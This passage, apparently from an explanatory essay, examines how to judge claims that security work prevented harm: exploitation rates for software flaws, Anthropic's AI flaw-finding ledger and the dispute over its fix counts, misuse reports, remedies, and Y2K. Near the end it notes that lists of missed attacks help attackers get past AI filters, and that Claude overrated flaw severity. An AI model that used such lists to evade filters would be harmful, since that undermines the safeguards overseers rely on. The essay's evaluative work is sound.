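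Critical flaws are more likely to be exploited than the average flaw. In a technology consultancy's analysis, *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, Heaton (2026) found evidence of exploitation for 626 of the 54,012 flaws with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10. That is 1.2 per cent, about 2.7 times the rate for all flaws in the same data. Multiplying VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent by 2.7 gives 3.8 per cent. This adjustment may be too large, because Heaton used current scores, and people often raise a flaw's score after somebody exploits it.

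| Chance of exploitation | Avoided loss | Return on $65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (VulnCheck, 2026) | $49,000 | −25% |
| 1.9% (VulnCheck, 2025) | $66,500 | 2% |
| 3.8% (adjusted for severity) | $133,000 | 105% |
| 15% (HackerOne) | $525,000 | 708% |

VulnCheck's ratio implies that the same repair breaks even in 2025 and loses money in 2026, although nothing about the lender or the flaw has changed. The ratio can fall just because people publish more flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software attacks, shows the numbers of published and exploited flaws side by side but deliberately does not divide one by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue official identifiers for flaws, which raises the number published without changing what attackers do.

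There are other reasons not to use 1.4 per cent for the lender. The ratio reflects conditions in which many users install patches promptly, but the lender needs to know what would happen if it left the flaw open. The ratio also covers recorded flaws, mostly in software that many organisations share, and counts a flaw as exploited if anyone used it against even one of those organisations. The lender's flaw is in its own system, and an attacker could get cash by exploiting it.

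Some flaws are far more dangerous than average. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, and VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the software to see who would attack them. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of the flaws being given official identifiers. Over 23 days, they attacked six of the newly published flaws, or at most 6 per cent. None of these six is in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so an analyst who relied on that catalogue would have put the exploitation rate at zero. Unlike OpenEMR's flaws, which were public, the lender's flaw was known only to the researcher who reported it.

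The lender doesn't need to settle on a rate of exploitation, because the repair breaks even at about 1.9 per cent, and the rate for a flaw that lets strangers obtain money is probably higher. If the lender's other fraud checks would have limited the loss to a third of $3.5 million, the break-even rate rises to 5.6 per cent, and the decision is less clear. In either case, HackerOne's example is not a good reason to believe the 708 per cent figure.

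### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The AI developer Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws that attackers could exploit. It reports them to the maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software, and publishes the results. On 2 November 2026, the dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed these totals:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
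| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the reported flaws, up from 6 per cent in May. That month, a message on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard's first totals, which were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched.

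VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes and calls the results "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how fixes are counted. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells competing information about which flaws matter. Cornelißen also runs a small AI service that finds flaws, so everyone in this dispute has some interest in it.

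Neither 217 nor 629 is a count of prevented attacks. If attackers would have exploited 1.4 per cent of the 629 flaws, the patches fixed about nine flaws that would have been exploited. If somebody else would have fixed half of those nine in time, and only half of the software's users install the patches, the benefit is equivalent to protecting every user from about two exploited flaws.

There is some evidence for each of these reductions. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed the patches. A patch may also fail. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading AI models write patches for six serious flaws and found that the models often closed only some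 of the routes an attacker could use. Maintainers may have written better patches for the flaws on Anthropic's list, but a count of patches doesn't measure their quality.

Two exploited flaws could still cause enormous harm. One flaw on the list would have let an attacker forge security certificates for any site and fool programs that relied on the encryption library wolfSSL. If losses from software flaws are heavy-tailed, a single patch like that could prevent more harm than the other 628 together. Severity ratings don't identify such cases well, because the model that discovers a flaw may overrate its severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

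VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially recorded flaws it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the danger was overstated. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4 per cent, we would expect about six. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. Many of the flaws are recent too, so attackers have had less time to use them. We can't tell from this count whether the flaws were harmless or the repairs worked.

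### Reports of disrupted misuse

AI developers also publish accounts of attacks and frauds that they say they helped to stop. In an update on its search for software flaws, Anthropic wrote that one of its models "helped to detect and prevent" a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank, after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The wording is careful, like the NSA's "contributed to", but a reader could easily forget the word "helped" and remember that AI stopped the theft.

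As with the $40,000 payment order, the harm prevented depends on whether the bank's other checks would have caught the transfer and how much money it could have recovered. The bank is much better placed to estimate both than Anthropic. Anthropic's account also omits the number of honest transfers the model flagged.

The verb that a developer chooses determines how much evidence it needs:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
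|---|---|
| "We banned 500 accounts" | The developer's own records |
| "We banned 500 criminals" | Proof of who the users were and what they intended |
| "We disrupted 500 frauds" | Knowledge of what those users did after the ban |
| "We prevented 500 frauds" | An estimate of what they would have achieved without the ban |

A developer can usually support the first claim in full and the second in part. It rarely sees what happens after a ban, because the user may open a new account or move to another company's model. The number of bans can also rise because more criminals are using the model, which is not a success. A developer that wants to claim more could contact the intended victims in a sample of cases, as investigators do after a crime.

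### Remedies and what they cost

An organisation has less freedom to choose flattering assumptions if it writes its assumptions down before it sees the results. The lender, for example, could record its estimate of the chance of exploitation before anyone knows which flaws researchers will find. Early assumptions may turn out to be wrong, in which case the organisation should publish the original estimate alongside the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the change raised or lowered the figure.

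Anthropic already publishes a hash of each flaw's description before it reveals the description, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so anyone can later check that Anthropic has not rewritten its finding. This check does not help establish whether an attacker would have used the flaw.

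Outside reviewers can correct much larger errors if they have access to the cases. The oversight board received classified briefings and saw the NSA's system at work. It let the intelligence agencies check its facts but not its conclusions. It also applied a demanding standard recommended by the 9/11 Commission, that the government prove a surveillance power "actually materially enhances security". This standard guards against inflated claims, but it can undervalue a mechanism that works mainly by deterrence, which leaves few cases to examine.

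Such reviews are slow and don't remove disagreement. The board reported more than seven years after a court first approved the phone-records programme under Section 215, and two of its five members disputed part of its analysis. It also had to rely on the government for information about the cases. Giving outside reviewers access to an AI developer puts users' privacy and trade secrets at risk, and a reviewer who depends on the developer for future work may hesitate to criticise it.

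Reviewing every claimed case may be impossible. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) said that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. Reviewing a random sample would take much less work. Suppose a developer claims to have stopped 1,000 attacks, and an outside reviewer checks 100 at random and finds that ten were real. The true number is then probably between about 50 and 180. The reviewer must choose the sample, because cases selected by the party making the claim, like the four the NSA made public, show little about the rest.

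Organisations should also publish false alarms and misses. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. A reader who knew this would put much less weight on the number of reports. But publishing failures exposes an organisation to criticism. Anthropic disclosed its duplicates and withdrawn findings, and VulnCheck used both to criticise the project. A rival that publishes nothing avoids this, so regulators may have to require disclosure from everyone.

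Misses are harder to publish safely, because attackers can use a list of attacks that got past a filter to get past it themselves. A developer could wait to publish them until it has fixed the weakness, or publish only the percentage of test attacks that succeed. It will never know about all the real attacks that its filter missed.

### When success looks like overreaction

People scrutinizing these claims can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that there was never any danger because no harm occurred. A well-known example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others concluded that the threat had never been real.

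A quiet outcome is weak evidence for either view. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent belief that the threat is real, meaning that a disaster will follow unless the repairs work. If the threat is not real, there will be no disaster in any case. Let e be the chance that the repairs work. After a quiet new year, our belief that the threat was real should be

e / (1 + e)

The belief would fall only from 50 to 49 per cent if we were 95 per cent confident in the repairs, but to 17 per cent if we gave them just a 20 per cent chance of working. Critics of a prevention programme therefore can't argue both that it was badly run and that the lack of disasters is no evidence about the threat. Its defenders can't treat the lack of disasters as evidence that the threat was real either, because it never raises the belief above 50 per cent.

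Tests and comparisons can provide better evidence than the claims of interested parties. Before 2000, engineers could set the clock forward on a test copy of a system to see whether it failed. These tests showed that some of the faults were real, but not how much damage they would have done or how quickly staff could have repaired them afterwards. If organisations that made few repairs also had few failures, much of the spending by other organisations may have been unnecessary, unless those that made few repairs used simpler systems or had received corrected software from their suppliers.

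AI developers can run a similar test. Suppose a company's filter against requests for help with cyberattacks has run for a year, and nobody knows of an attack that used the company's model. A manager proposes removing the filter because it annoys customers. Engineers could first rerun a sample of the blocked requests without the filter and ask security experts whether the answers would have helped an attacker more than other available tools. If so, the lack of known attacks is a poor reason to remove the filter.
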